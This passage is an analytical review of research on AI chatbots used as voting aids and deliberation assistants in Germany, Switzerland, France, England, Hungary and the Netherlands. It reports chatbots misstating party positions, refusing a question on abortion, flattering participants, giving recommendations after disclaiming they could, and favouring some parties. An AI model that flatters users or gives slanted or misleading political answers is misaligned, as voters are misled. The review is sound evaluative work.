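Martin Schiele, the head of AIUI, had noticed this in 2024. He told heise online that his team had first used the Wahl-O-Mat questions as a guide but had not always found a concrete answer in the manifestos. The Wahl-O-Mat statements draw on manifestos, according to the Düsseldorf account, but a statement inspired by one party's manifesto may concern something that another party never wrote about.

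The Greens agreed that Germany should push for the removal of the higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. TU Dortmund's *Analyse von KI-Wahlhilfen* (2025), a set of sample questions and answers from the study, prints the party's justification next to two answers from wahl.chat. In the first, wahl.chat said that the Greens supported the European Commission in its negotiations with China over dumping, and concluded that they would probably oppose removing the tariffs. Asked the same question two days later, wahl.chat gave the same information about the Commission but said it could not derive the party's position because the materials contained no explicit statement on removal.

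The researchers counted both answers as wrong. In TU Dortmund's *TU Team Investigates Error Susceptibility of AI Voting Aids* (2025), Marlies Hafer, one of the team's statisticians, describes them as both different and incorrect. The second one did misreport the Greens' Wahl-O-Mat answer. But if the manifesto had no explicit position, the chatbot's response was close to ideal for a chatbot confined to that manifesto, because it gave the relevant facts without guessing.

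Even the first wrong answer is understandable, because most of the Greens' own justification is about unfair Chinese competition and backing the Commission, and the statement that tariffs should be a last resort comes only towards the end. A careful person who read everything except that sentence would probably have guessed wrong too.

The scoring was even harsher on WAHLWEISE. Dormuth and colleagues recorded an answer as "neutral" if the chatbot gave no clear party stance, reported missing context or refused to reply. The chatbot's filter blocked the statement on abortion for all five parties, for example. Each of those refusals counted as a mismatch unless the party was neutral. The 54 percent figure therefore includes both refusals and false answers. A refusal is a fault in a voting aid, but a much less serious one than giving the voter false information.

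So neither 25 nor 54 percent measures fidelity to the manifestos. The true rate of unfaithful answers might be lower, for the reasons above. It might also be higher, because a model's correct guess about a party's position counts as a match even when the manifesto doesn't address the issue.

To find out, someone would have to check all 190 combinations of party and statement against the five manifestos and note where the manifesto gives an answer. That would take about 32 hours at ten minutes each. The Dortmund team had little time, since the Wahl-O-Mat statements came out on February 6 and the election was on February 23. They finished questioning wahl.chat by February 11. The study was a quick public warning, and it holds up well as one, because no gap in the manifestos can excuse the answer about the SPD and Ukraine.

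### What the developers say

Neither team appears to have published a reply to the study, though both have defended their chatbots in general terms. Michel Schimpf, one of wahl.chat's developers, was interviewed four days before the election for *German AI chatbot seeks to make it easier for voters to decide* (Huber, 2025). He said the team had instructed the model to avoid judgmental adjectives and to work from sources, which users could open with one click. He conceded that complete objectivity was difficult, but asked what the alternatives were, since Facebook and X are not objective either.

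The comparison with social media is fair, and so is the point about manifestos, which can run to a hundred pages or more. Schimpf had heard from politicians who used the chatbot to understand their own party's program. Links to sources are also useful. Zhu and colleagues built an earlier voting chatbot without retrieval, and many of the 331 people who tried it said its lack of sources was a reason not to trust it.

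But links protect readers mainly against invented claims, and the worst answers here were not invented. A voter who followed the link in the heating answer would have found the FDP's real words on carbon trading, and might well have been reassured. A voter who was told that the SPD's manifesto did not mention military aid to Ukraine had no link to follow, and could check the answer only by searching the manifesto, which the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary.

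Schiele told heise online that a completely secure, error-free system is not feasible, but WAHLWEISE's website promised users they could "be sure" of voting for the party that truly represents their interests. Emmanuel Müller, who directs the institute behind the study, agrees that a chatbot lets people go deeper into a subject than the Wahl-O-Mat does, but he wants some form of certification first.

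There is also evidence that voters learn from such tools. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) found this gain with another chatbot that retrieves its material, and found no change in how people rated the parties. As with BallotBot's quiz scores, average knowledge can rise even if some voters learn something false about one party.

### Newer models

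GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since. A current one would probably handle the word "allowed" correctly. When the researchers put some questions to wahl.chat again between February 18 and 21, they could not reproduce all of their results, and they suspected that updates or the chatbot's use of live web sources were the cause. In March 2026 the researchers' institute restated the original figures without reporting a new test (RC Trust, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a later test of either chatbot, so the 2025 percentages are weak evidence of how well a similar tool would do today.

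Better models alone won't keep answers within the manifestos. A strong model may have learned from its training data that the FDP opposes bans on gas boilers, and answer correctly whether or not the manifesto mentions them. Most voters would welcome that answer, but it would rest on material that no party had approved, and it would still pass a comparison with the Wahl-O-Mat.

A retest should therefore start by recording which questions the manifestos cover and where. Testers could then check each claim in an answer against the text, and check that the chatbot declines to answer if, and only if, the manifesto does not cover the question. wahl.chat's second answer on Chinese cars might pass, while WAHLWEISE's answers on Ukraine would fail. Testers should separately check that each linked passage exists and that it supports the chatbot's conclusion. The passage linked in the heating answer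 exists but does not support the conclusion.

More recent research looks at general-purpose chatbots that recommend a party, where there is no manifesto to check the answer against. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German survey respondents and asked which party each should choose. For most respondents, following the advice would have brought their vote closer to their views. But the model recommended the AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and almost never recommended the Left Party or its newer offshoot, the BSW. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, reports that the Dutch data protection authority found popular chatbots heavily over-recommending two of fifteen parties.

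The Dortmund team had found GPT-4o closest to the Left Party and furthest from the AfD. Agreeing or disagreeing with statements is a different task from matching voters to parties, so the two German results don't contradict each other. Still, using the 2025 finding to predict which parties Gemini would favor in 2026 would have given the opposite of the actual result.

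## A chatbot added to a shared briefing: the Lausanne street experiment and a German citizens' assembly

People who used BallotBot or the German voting chatbots read a chatbot's answers in place of the guide or the manifestos. Organizers could instead give everyone the same curated briefing first, then let them put questions to an AI adviser that answers from a fixed corpus. Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) argue for this order in *Beyond the Townhall*. In October 2025 they tried it on a plan to redesign a street, adapted from a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland.

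A bad answer does less damage when the chatbot is added to a shared briefing, because the person who gets it has still seen the same core facts as everyone else and can sometimes check the answer against them. But a briefing covers only what its writers chose to include, and people's questions tend to go beyond that.

### Why a conversation can't replace a briefing

Hausladen and colleagues call dialogue a poor substitute for curation, because people do not know what they have failed to understand. They cite psychological research showing that people overestimate how deeply they understand things. Someone who has never heard of permeable paving will not ask how much rainwater it holds, but a briefing gives them that information anyway. The Swiss government applies this principle before federal votes by sending households a booklet that explains each proposal and the arguments around it.

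A booklet can't respond to one reader's confusion, though, and the researchers see a use for AI here. Students ask far more questions with a private tutor than in a classroom, and a language model could give every citizen something like a tutor. The briefing would give everyone the essentials, and the chatbot would answer each person's remaining questions.

This seems right to me, but it depends heavily on who decides what the essentials are. If a briefing leaves out something awkward, people again have to ask for it. The experiment included an example of this.

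The Lausanne experiment also filled a gap in the research by studying local planning. Experiments with AI in deliberation usually cover topics such as immigration or Brexit, on which people already have opinions and some knowledge, but most residents know nothing about a street plan until the city tells them.

### Six blocks of information and two chatbots

The researchers recruited 200 people through Prolific. Nearly two thirds lived in the United Kingdom and none lived in Switzerland. Participants played citizens of a fictional city, Ville d'Ordinaire, which wanted to add bike lanes, benches and greenery to a street and remove parking spaces. The briefing's six blocks covered residents' involvement, traffic, parking, tree canopy, biodiversity and "sponge" pavement that soaks up rain.

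About half the participants got the briefing as text and still images, much as a city website would present it. The others watched 360-degree video clips of the street, with a narrator who tied each fact to something visible. Participants then wrote down what they remembered and talked to two chatbots, one after the other. Afterward, they voted on the plan and could send suggestions to the city.

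The first chatbot, Flo, answered factual questions. The second, Gustavo, was meant to prompt reflection, and its instructions were to bring out trade-offs, encourage people to take other perspectives and ask open follow-up questions. Both ran on GPT-4o, which also generated wahl.chat's answers. They shared a "fact pack", which the researchers had written from Lausanne's planning documents, and a set of prepared responses to expected questions.

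The researchers put the entire fact pack into the instructions that the model received before every reply, so neither chatbot searched for anything. This rules out failed searches like WAHLWEISE's on military aid to Ukraine. The method works only if the text is short enough for the model to read whole. Current models can read much longer texts than a fact pack about one street, so other projects could probably do the same. The researchers are also publishing the full instructions, so critics can read everything the chatbots had to work from.

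Both groups received the same facts but differed in what they remembered. When asked what they recalled, video viewers wrote more (22.3 words on average, against 15.9) and got more of the numbers right. For the tree canopy block, text readers were more likely to recall that parking would disappear, while video viewers focused more on the environmental benefits. Later, 68 percent of the video group sent the city positive comments, compared with 53 percent of the text group.

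This is a little alarming because a reviewer could approve every word of the script and still miss the change in emphasis, which came from the presentation. In the traffic block, the narrator asks viewers to listen to "the steady rush of engines" and then to the same street after the redesign. A shopkeeper worried about parking might have objected to that sound effect. If organizers use video for the shared baseline, reviewers need to watch the finished video.

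### What people wanted to know

Using the chatbots was optional, but 198 of the 200 participants wrote to Flo. The researchers found that 55 percent of the questions in the text group did not concern any of the six blocks, compared with 46 percent in the video group. Hausladen and colleagues think this suggests that a more memorable briefing keeps the conversation closer to material the city can vouch for. They may be right, but the difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.07).

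Of the questions that fell within the six blocks, 75 percent went beyond the material participants had seen. The rest were requests for something already in the briefing, such as a figure the person had forgotten.

If a city restricted a chatbot to the briefing alone, three out of four questions about the briefing's own subjects would have no answer there. A better model wouldn't change this, because the gap comes from what people are curious about. The figure doesn't mean that Flo could not answer three quarters of the questions, since the fact pack was broader than the briefing. The researchers don't report how many questions the fact pack failed to cover.

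Some of the questions were very specific. One participant asked whether the newly planted trees would be well rooted, since urban trees often fail, and another asked about leaf collection. A short briefing would sensibly leave out leaf collection, but it's a reasonable question from someone who lives near the trees.

Hausladen and colleagues looked for information in the chatbots' answers that was not in the fact pack and found few cases. In one conversation, a participant's repeated prompting led a chatbot to go beyond the pack, and in a handful of others a chatbot converted a figure into the participant's currency or units. All the additions were correct.

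That is a much better record than wahl.chat's with the same model, though the two tests differ. The Lausanne check covered only additions, so it would not have caught an omission like BallotBot's missing cost estimate. The result is encouraging, but this was about the easiest case for fidelity, because the corpus was short and on a single subject, the model read all of it, and answers to the common questions were prepared in advance.

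### Answering more questions or staying within the approved text

Organizers using this arrangement have to choose how tightly to restrict the chatbot. If they keep it to the approved text, it will have to decline many reasonable questions. If they let it use what the model learned in training, it can answer nearly any question, probably including the one about tree roots quite well, but people will read answers that nobody on either side of the dispute has approved.

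Hausladen and colleagues chose the restricted version for Flo, and several participants noticed. One complained that the chatbots "were limited in their knowledge". Flo was instructed to send people to Gustavo when a question fell outside the fact pack or called for interpretation. Gustavo had the same fact pack, so people with an unanswered factual question were sent to a chatbot with no more information. One participant described being referred on as "a bit wasting my time". It would have been better to name a person at the city who could find the answer.

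The researchers partly remedied this by using pilot runs to find out what people would ask. Participants wanted to know what the project would cost and how long construction would take. The briefing covered neither subject because the researchers had modeled it on the official consultation documents, which also left them out. So before the experiment, the researchers added answers on both to the chatbots' material.

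I think writing answers before launch is the most useful idea in the study. Because the text is fixed, rivals can read and object to it, as they can with a page of a booklet. Prewritten answers also let the fact pack cover more without the model generating its own answers. Courts and public agencies have taken the idea further, with whole banks of pre-approved answers.

In the experiment, 36 percent of participants asked Flo what the project would cost, and 15 percent asked how long it would take. Nearly two thirds therefore voted on a public works project without asking Flo the price, though a few of them may have learned it from Gustavo. Everyone could have had the information, as Hausladen and colleagues point out, but it reached only the people who asked.

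By the researchers' own argument, the cost belonged in the briefing. They left it out because they wanted to mirror the real documents, and they present the result as exposing a gap in the city's communication. A city running a pilot for its own use has no such reason to omit it. It should put the answers to common questions in the briefing, where everyone will see them, and leave the rarer ones to the chatbot. Someone will have to decide what counts as common, but I think a question asked by a third of people clearly qualifies.

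A pilot can miss rare questions. Suppose that one voter in 200 would ask a particular question. There is about a 37 percent chance that nobody in a pilot of 200 people would ask it, but if 20,000 voters used the chatbot, about a hundred would. There may be a great many such questions, and together they could make up a large part of what the chatbot is asked.

It also matters who takes part in the pilot. Hausladen and colleagues see an advantage in using people from elsewhere, because the city can test its materials without influencing the residents it will later consult. They are probably right that any reader would notice a missing price. But an online worker in Manchester is unlikely to ask, as residents would, whether delivery vans can still stop outside a particular bakery.

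### Whose facts were in the fact pack

The researchers wrote the fact pack from the planning documents of the city that was proposing the project. I have treated it as vetted so far, but people with opposing interests did not review it.

The prepared responses favored the project even more. Hausladen and colleagues explain in an appendix that these contained the project's own talking points. The responses acknowledge a concern and then present the project's case, and some attribute objections to habit or opposition rather than evidence. The researchers connect this to complaints from participants who thought the chatbots favored the plan. One participant wrote of "never really talking about the issues", and others likened the AI to a salesperson.

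The chatbots rarely left the fact pack, but this is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot that faithfully repeats one side's talking points is still slanted. Hausladen and colleagues write that a restricted chatbot keeps to information that the municipality has provided and vetted, but the municipality is a party to the dispute. In California's voter guide, the municipality would be closest to the campaign in favor, and the campaign against would also get a page.

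Critics would have been easy to find. The researchers collected 64 comments posted under two newspaper articles about the real Lausanne project, and a language model classified half of them as negative. Commenters objected to the design, the public expense and the behavior of cyclists, and some worried about pedestrians' safety. A few of these people could have read the fact pack and the prepared responses in an afternoon.

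Flattery is another way a chatbot can influence people without saying anything false. Eight participants, or 4 percent, remarked that the chatbots, especially Gustavo, tended to agree, flatter or reassure too much. This was partly because Gustavo was instructed always to reflect the participant's input. The share of participants who were flattered could be far higher, because these eight raised it unprompted in written comments, and people who enjoy flattery don't usually complain about it.

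### What near-universal approval hides

We can't tell from the experiment whether any of this affected how people voted, because almost everyone approved the plan, including 97 percent of the video group and 95 percent of the text group. About eight people out of 200 didn't.

Approval was so high that a persuasive video or a slanted answer had hardly anyone left to persuade. The lack of a difference between the two groups is therefore very weak evidence about whether the video would change votes on a plan that divided people. Hausladen and colleagues make the same point and call for a test on a more divisive project.

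Even a more divisive project would not be enough to measure the chatbots' influence, because everyone in the experiment had access to the two chatbots and nobody voted both before and after the conversations. Researchers would need another group that gets the briefing but no chatbot to learn what the chatbots add, and a version of the fact pack that both sides had reviewed to learn what the talking points add.

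Participants also had no stake in the outcome, since they would never have to park in Ville d'Ordinaire. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also suggest that good platform design helped make their participants' tone friendlier than that of the newspaper commenters. The simpler explanation is that the commenters had to live with the project, and that angry people are more likely to comment.

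Four participants were negative throughout, one of them convinced that the plan was a first step towards caging people in "15 minutes" prisons. The researchers count it as a limitation that Gustavo could not get these four to consider positive aspects or other perspectives, and they recommend in-person discussion for people with entrenched resistance to sustainability measures. But if the purpose is to inform a vote, failing to soften opponents isn't obviously a fault. I would want to know whether Gustavo pressed the plan's many supporters just as hard to consider its drawbacks, because the complaints about flattery suggest that it may not have.

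### The Wuppertal chatbot, built from what the experts said

A German project has since used a similar arrangement in a real mini-public. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes an assembly in a mid-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia that discussed how to encourage democratic participation. According to Blank, this was the first mini-public in Germany to offer participants an AI system designed for the purpose. Political scientists and computer scientists at the University of Wuppertal built the chatbot and filled its database with the information the assembly's experts had provided. Participants could question it whenever they liked.

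In the University of Wuppertal's *Working for more political participation* (2025), an article published before the trial, Blank explains that one reason for building the chatbot is that not everyone dares to ask a question in front of an audience. Another is that an expert's presentation can affect how participants understand a subject and what they think of it. A chatbot lets people ask without embarrassment and answers in simple language.

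Both are real problems, and the chatbot may well help with the shyness. I'm less sure it would help with the experts' delivery. Putting a talk into simple language means rewriting it, which changes the emphasis. If an economist says that a policy "could, under some conditions" raise rents, the chatbot might simplify this to say that it raises rents. The economist would object, but probably won't be there to correct it.

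Filling the database with the experts' information keeps the chatbot's answers close to what everyone was told, since the participants received that information too. A participant who doubts an answer can ask the others at the table whether the speaker really said that.

The drawback is likely to be narrower coverage. If people in Wuppertal's assembly were anything like the participants in the Lausanne experiment, most of their questions went beyond what the speakers covered. Blank's team observed the whole process, surveyed participants before, during and after it, and interviewed some of them. The team wanted to find out, among other things, how people reacted to the chatbot and how it affected the deliberation. Blank presented the paper at a political science conference in September 2026, but its abstract only refers to answers and does not include them.

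A chatbot built from expert talks also takes on any slant in the talks. The same institute ran a separate assembly on energy cooperatives in the town of Frechen in April 2026 and asked participants about the speakers. According to the University of Wuppertal's *Gemeinsam Energien gestalten* (2026), 60 percent of the 40 people who answered during the event agreed at least somewhat that the talks were balanced and politically neutral, while 22.5 percent disagreed. Of the eight speakers, one had helped found an energy cooperative, another chaired the supervisory boards of two, and a third was an energy adviser at an association of about 2,800 cooperatives. Participants were not rating a chatbot, but if organizers had built one from those talks, the people who found the talks one-sided would have had good reason to find its answers one-sided too.

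Organizers told the Wuppertal team that they hoped AI would make citizens' assemblies cheaper, but the chatbot needs a new set of documents for every assembly. The project's leader, Detlef Sack, said before the trial that it might not be worth the effort. I think the chatbot also needs review by rivals, which would make it even more expensive.

### A wider corpus in Kirklees

Researchers in northern England tried a broader set of documents. Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby (2026), in *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action*, report on two small discussion events in Ravensthorpe, part of the Kirklees district, in April 2026. A community center recruited the 29 participants, who drew up proposals for local climate action. One group of 14 worked without AI, and the other group of 15 had an assistant that used retrieval-augmented generation on selected scientific reports and on national,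 regional and council policies. Experts tested the assistant before the event, and the team fixed the problems they reported.

A facilitator at each table typed in the group's question and read the answer aloud, so participants did not chat with the assistant privately. I like this procedure because everyone at the table hears the same answer and anyone can object to it, which restores some of what a plenary session with experts provides. The procedure also takes time. The group with the assistant produced 18 proposals, against 24 in the other group.

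Two council officers and a researcher scored the proposals without knowing which group had written them, and on average they rated the AI group's proposals about 37 percent higher. The difference was large, and all three scored the AI group higher. But with only one group using the assistant and one without it, and three tables in each, it's hard to separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of who was in each group.

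An extract from one exchange in the report shows what a loose restriction looks like in practice. A participant asked how climate change affects Ravensthorpe. The assistant rightly replied that it had no specific information about Ravensthorpe, then gave the risk assessment for Kirklees as a whole. It could have stopped at either point. But it went on to reason that Ravensthorpe, which it had earlier called a suburb, might be particularly vulnerable to flooding and changes in ecosystems, "being a rural area".

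Everyone at the table had come through the local community center, so they were well placed to notice if the chatbot was wrong about the area. In the printed extract, nobody objects. The participants thank the facilitator, one says "I didn't even know", and they start writing flood risks on sticky notes. The flood risk may be real, since the River Calder runs nearby. But people will correct a chatbot only if they feel entitled to, and the facilitators worried that an assistant might lead people to trust their own experience less. In the AI group, some participants rated their knowledge of climate change lower after the event than before.

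### Panoramic and the French convention on the end of life

France has a chatbot with a much larger corpus and a different audience. A citizens' convention of 185 people met nine times to advise on whether the country should legalize assisted dying. Make.org, a civic technology organization, then built Panoramic to let the rest of the public ask what happened at the convention. Democracy Technologies interviewed David Mas of Make.org about Panoramic, together with Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who sat on the convention's governance committee.

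Panoramic works by retrieval. It searches the recorded plenary sessions and the convention's final report, then passes about 30 to 50 results to a language model, which writes the answer. BallotBot probably worked from five at a time. Retrieving more passages makes the software less likely to miss the relevant one, but it also gives the model more to condense, and so more choices about what to drop. Mas said that the tool does not hallucinate when people ask honest questions, but that it "can miss things".

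Mas also had an answer to the coverage problem. Because the members of a convention roughly represent the population, Mas argued, any question a citizen might have has probably come up in the debates and been answered by an expert or by the members themselves. This argument has some merit, since a corpus that grew out of nine meetings' worth of questions should cover far more than a briefing that a few officials wrote in advance.

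But a broad corpus isn't necessarily balanced. Landemore complained that Panoramic mostly repeated what the experts had said, because they were the people who had been filmed. The citizens did much of their talking in small working groups, which, as far as Landemore could tell, nobody recorded. Someone who asks Panoramic about the euthanasia debate may therefore get the arguments the citizens heard but learn little about those they made to each other.

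Recording the working groups would help, but members often don't want to be quoted, and they need somewhere to think aloud. Landemore suggested publishing the exchanges without names. Mas replied that people address each other by name and have recognizable ways of speaking, so Make.org was considering anonymous summaries instead. The chatbot would then be summarizing summaries, and its answers wouldn't be worth much until someone had checked the summaries it was given. Make.org was working with French researchers to test its summaries for bias and hallucinations.

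Mas presented the fact that "nobody edits the answers for you" as an advantage. The promise that no official is filtering the debate is appealing, and Landemore valued the tool mainly because it opens the convention to scrutiny, but it also means that nobody has vetted the answers. Panoramic's users, unlike the participants in Lausanne or Wuppertal, may arrive with no briefing at all. Landemore saw more potential in the tool if France paired such conventions with referendums, when millions of voters would want information they could trust. The citizens' own report, or a short version checked by both sides, could then go to every voter first.

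## Why the same question gets different answers: tests around Hungary's 2026 election

A chatbot can give two people different answers even when they type the same words. In March 2026, shortly before Hungary's parliamentary election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based campaign group, tested ChatGPT and Gemini for this. The researchers sent each message ten times, which let them see which parts of an answer stayed the same. Neither chatbot was working from approved documents, so the test didn't show how an adviser restricted to such documents would have done.

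### Ten runs of the same message

Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report published five days before the vote, tested two chatbots. The researchers took the positions of five parties from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting-advice tool, and for each party made a profile of a voter who agrees with it on everything. They pasted the voter's views into the free version of each chatbot and asked either whom to vote for or what percentage of the views each party shared. They ran each combination of profile, chatbot and question ten times, for 200 runs in all. Every run used the same browser, language setting and Hungarian internet location, and began in a clean session, so earlier conversations should not have affected the answer.

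The preliminary results cover two voter profiles, one for Fidesz, which had governed for sixteen years, and one for Tisza, its main challenger. When the Fidesz voter asked for advice, Gemini identified Fidesz as the right party all ten times, and ChatGPT did so five times. At that rate, if two people with identical views sent ChatGPT the same message, there would be an even chance that it pointed only one of them to Fidesz.

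The chatbots did much worse with the Tisza voter. Gemini identified Tisza once in ten runs. ChatGPT never did, and it mentioned the party in only two answers. In half its answers, it gave as the closest match the Democratic Coalition (DK), a small party that polls put below the 5 percent needed to enter parliament. Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority. GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, a news report on the full study that followed in July, says that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90 percent of cases rather than 100, which over ten runs is a difference of one answer.

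Very little of this is run-to-run variation, since a chatbot that misses the same party ten times out of ten is making a consistent error. One likely reason, which GMX mentions, is that Tisza rose quickly after 2024 and the models may have relied on older information. That would also explain why both chatbots, in every answer to the Tisza voter, discussed parties that were not running. In *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI*, a summary for Liberties, Arning (2026) says there is no indication that the bias was deliberate. An organizer could probably have prevented both errors by giving the chatbot a current list of parties and their positions.

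The match scores were less stable. For the same Fidesz voter, ChatGPT gave the Socialists (MSZP) a match of 25 to 35 percent in one run and 60 to 70 percent in another, although the party had no national list in the election. A conventional voting-advice tool compares answers one by one, so a voter who agrees with a party on 12 of 30 statements gets 40 percent every time. The chatbots can't have been reliably comparing answers this way. The parties they scored also changed from run to run. Gemini scored the far-right Mi Hazánk in 45 percent of runs and the satirical party MKKP in 40 percent, though both were on the ballot. ChatGPT scored MKKP in 5 percent of runs, apparently one run out of twenty.

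Both chatbots often began by saying that they could not recommend a party or calculate an exact match, then gave detailed guidance anyway. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Simon suggests that the careful opening may have made the answers seem more trustworthy. That is plausible, but the study included no voters, so it couldn't test the idea.

Ten runs show that answers vary but give only a rough idea of how often. Liberties tested each chatbot on a single day, on a laptop, and calls its findings indicative. The test is also limited because few real voters agree with one party about everything. Liberties fairly faults the chatbots for reducing a vote to unweighted agreement on issues and ignoring tactical voting, but its own test defines the right answer in the same way.

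### Fifteen hundred voters and two favorite parties

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ran a larger test in October 2025. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority gave 1,500 fictitious voter profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok and asked each for the three best-matching parties. The hard-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56 percent of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80 percent, according to the authority's announcement, *AP warns* (2025). Some parties almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs exactly.

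The announcement describes changing the voter but doesn't mention sending the same message twice, so we can't use the test to measure how answers vary between runs. The test found the reverse problem, with people of different views getting the same advice. A chatbot that recommended the PVV to everybody would pass any consistency test. A useful test has to both repeat identical messages and vary relevant details, and check that the answer changes only in the second case.

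Chatbots favor different parties in different countries. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, a summary of tests in February and March 2026, reports that chatbots recommended three Danish parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the center and Liberal Alliance on the right. An organizer therefore can't correct for this by assuming that chatbots lean one way.

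Most people still don't ask chatbots for this kind of help. In *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?*, de León, Votta and colleagues describe a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens in which one in ten said they were likely to. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17 percent said so.

### A hundred runs with the randomness turned down

Of these tests, a German one repeated its questions the most. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe asked three models for their own opinion on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements from the 2025 election, 100 times per statement. The models had to reply with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

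Even with the zero setting, some answers varied. DeepSeek varied the least, with no pronounced variation on any statement. ChatGPT varied noticeably on one statement in English and four in German. Grok, tested only in English, varied the most, on subjects including asylum, taxes and pensions. The exact counts matter less than the fact that answers varied at all, because the ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo, was already old.

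This is still far more consistent than what Liberties saw, probably in large part because of the answer format. A one-word reply can vary at only one point, while a page of voting advice can vary at hundreds. An organizer who tests an adviser with multiple-choice questions may therefore overestimate how consistent its answers to participants will be.

### Where the differences come from

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. If token *i* has the score *z*<sub>i</sub> and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

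*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

Suppose a model has written "The party closest to your views is" and, at a temperature of 1, gives Fidesz a probability of 60 percent and one other party 40 percent. In ten runs, it will name Fidesz about six times. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 69 and 31 percent, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model names Fidesz almost every time.

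Small chances of choosing a less likely token add up over a long answer. If a model had a 99 percent chance of choosing the most likely token at each of 200 steps, it would do so at every step in only about 13 percent of runs. Most departures are harmless, such as "big" instead of "large", but some determine which party or which cost the answer mentions first, and the rest of the text then builds on that choice.

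At a temperature of zero the model should always take the highest-scoring token, so the remaining variation probably comes partly from rounding. Providers process many people's requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the machine adds numbers. That order can affect the result because computers round as they go. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real systems keep more digits, so the errors are tiny, but they can still change which token scores highest when two are almost tied. Kurtulus and Kruspe don't identify what caused the variation they found.

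Other differences appear over days or weeks. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and the person asking cannot see that it has changed. Live web search adds pages that were not there the day before. The Dortmund researchers suspected these two causes when wahl.chat's answers changed. During a campaign, those involved in the dispute can also publish new pages for the chatbot to find.

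All of these can change the answer even when the same person sends the same message. Other causes depend on who is asking. A person who began the conversation by asking about taxes may later get an answer about schools that dwells on their cost. A memory feature can bring in details from conversations weeks earlier, such as the user's job or politics. The message also contains cues about the user, including its language, its spelling and remarks such as "as a landlord".

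### What an organizer can switch off

Someone using a free chatbot controls very little of this. An organizer who builds an adviser through a provider's developer service controls much more.

Pinning the model means requesting a dated version that the provider has promised not to change. This prevents silent updates until the provider retires that version, which is enough for a weekend assembly. For a consultation lasting a year, it may be safer to run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep. Switching off memory has little downside, since participants don't need an adviser that remembers last month. Switching off search keeps the source material from changing, but then somebody has to update it. Otherwise the adviser may discuss parties that aren't on the ballot, as the chatbots in Hungary did.

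Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the random choice, but some providers don't allow it for their reasoning models. Removing the arithmetic differences requires software that adds numbers in the same order however busy the server is, and such software tends to be slower. An easier option is to store the first answer and return it to anyone who sends the identical message.

People seldom send identical messages. One participant asks "What will it cost?" and another asks "Who's paying for all this?" As the German voting chatbots showed, even a small change of wording can lead the software to a different passage. Some questions also contain a claim. EDMO, a European network that monitors disinformation, reports a test of four chatbots before the Hungarian vote that included this question: which party should I choose if I don't want Brussels to take away the 13th and 14th monthly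 pension payments? An adviser with every setting fixed would answer that question the same way each time, but it could give a quite different answer to someone who asked neutrally whether the EU wanted to cut Hungarian pensions. Fixing the settings can't prevent this, so the organizer should include loaded wordings in the tests before launch.

Whether to keep conversation history is a harder choice. The organizer could have the software treat every message as the start of a new conversation, but then it could not properly answer a follow-up such as "and how long would that take?" Most organizers will probably keep the history and accept some variation in the answers.

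Fixed settings can give everyone the same wrong answer, but they are still an improvement for an organizer. If a reviewer finds the mistake, everyone who asked that question needs the same correction. Without them, a mistake that turns up in one run out of ten may not appear when the reviewer tries the question.

### Telling personalization from chance

If a tenant and a landlord ask an adviser about rent control and get different answers, the reason could be who they are or chance. Asking each version of the question many times can show which. If the adviser mentions the risk to housing supply in 70 percent of its answers to people who say they are tenants and in 70 percent of its answers to people who say they are landlords, its answers vary but don't depend on who is asking. If the figures are 50 and 90 percent, the answers do depend on who is asking, even though many pairs of answers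 will look alike.

The Hungarian, Dutch and Danish tests all varied the user's political views and asked for a recommendation. The recommendation was supposed to change with those views, and the complaint was that it changed too little or in the wrong direction. None of the tests checked whether a chatbot describes the same policy differently to left-wing and right-wing users, which matters more for an adviser that explains proposals without making recommendations.

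The German audit comes closest to evidence, because the language of a question is a cue about the person asking. ChatGPT agreed with the Greens on 58 percent of the statements when prompted in English and 84 percent when prompted in German. Its agreement with the AfD also rose, from 11 to 26 percent. Since the Greens and the AfD disagree about most things, ChatGPT probably chose "neutral" less often in German rather than moving towards either party. Parties rarely answer "neutral", so fewer neutral answers would tend to raise its agreement with both. If so, an immigrant asking in English might have found the same model more evasive than a neighbor asking in German.

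That result concerns a model's opinions, and an adviser answering factual questions from a fixed corpus might be less sensitive to who is asking. An organizer can check this by asking each of the main questions twenty times with no introduction, twenty times as a self-described conservative pensioner and twenty times as a left-wing student, then listing which figures and arguments appear in each set. If the answers to the pensioner or the student repeatedly omit an argument against the proposal that appears in the other sets, the adviser is giving that person a different briefing.

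### The case for tailored explanations

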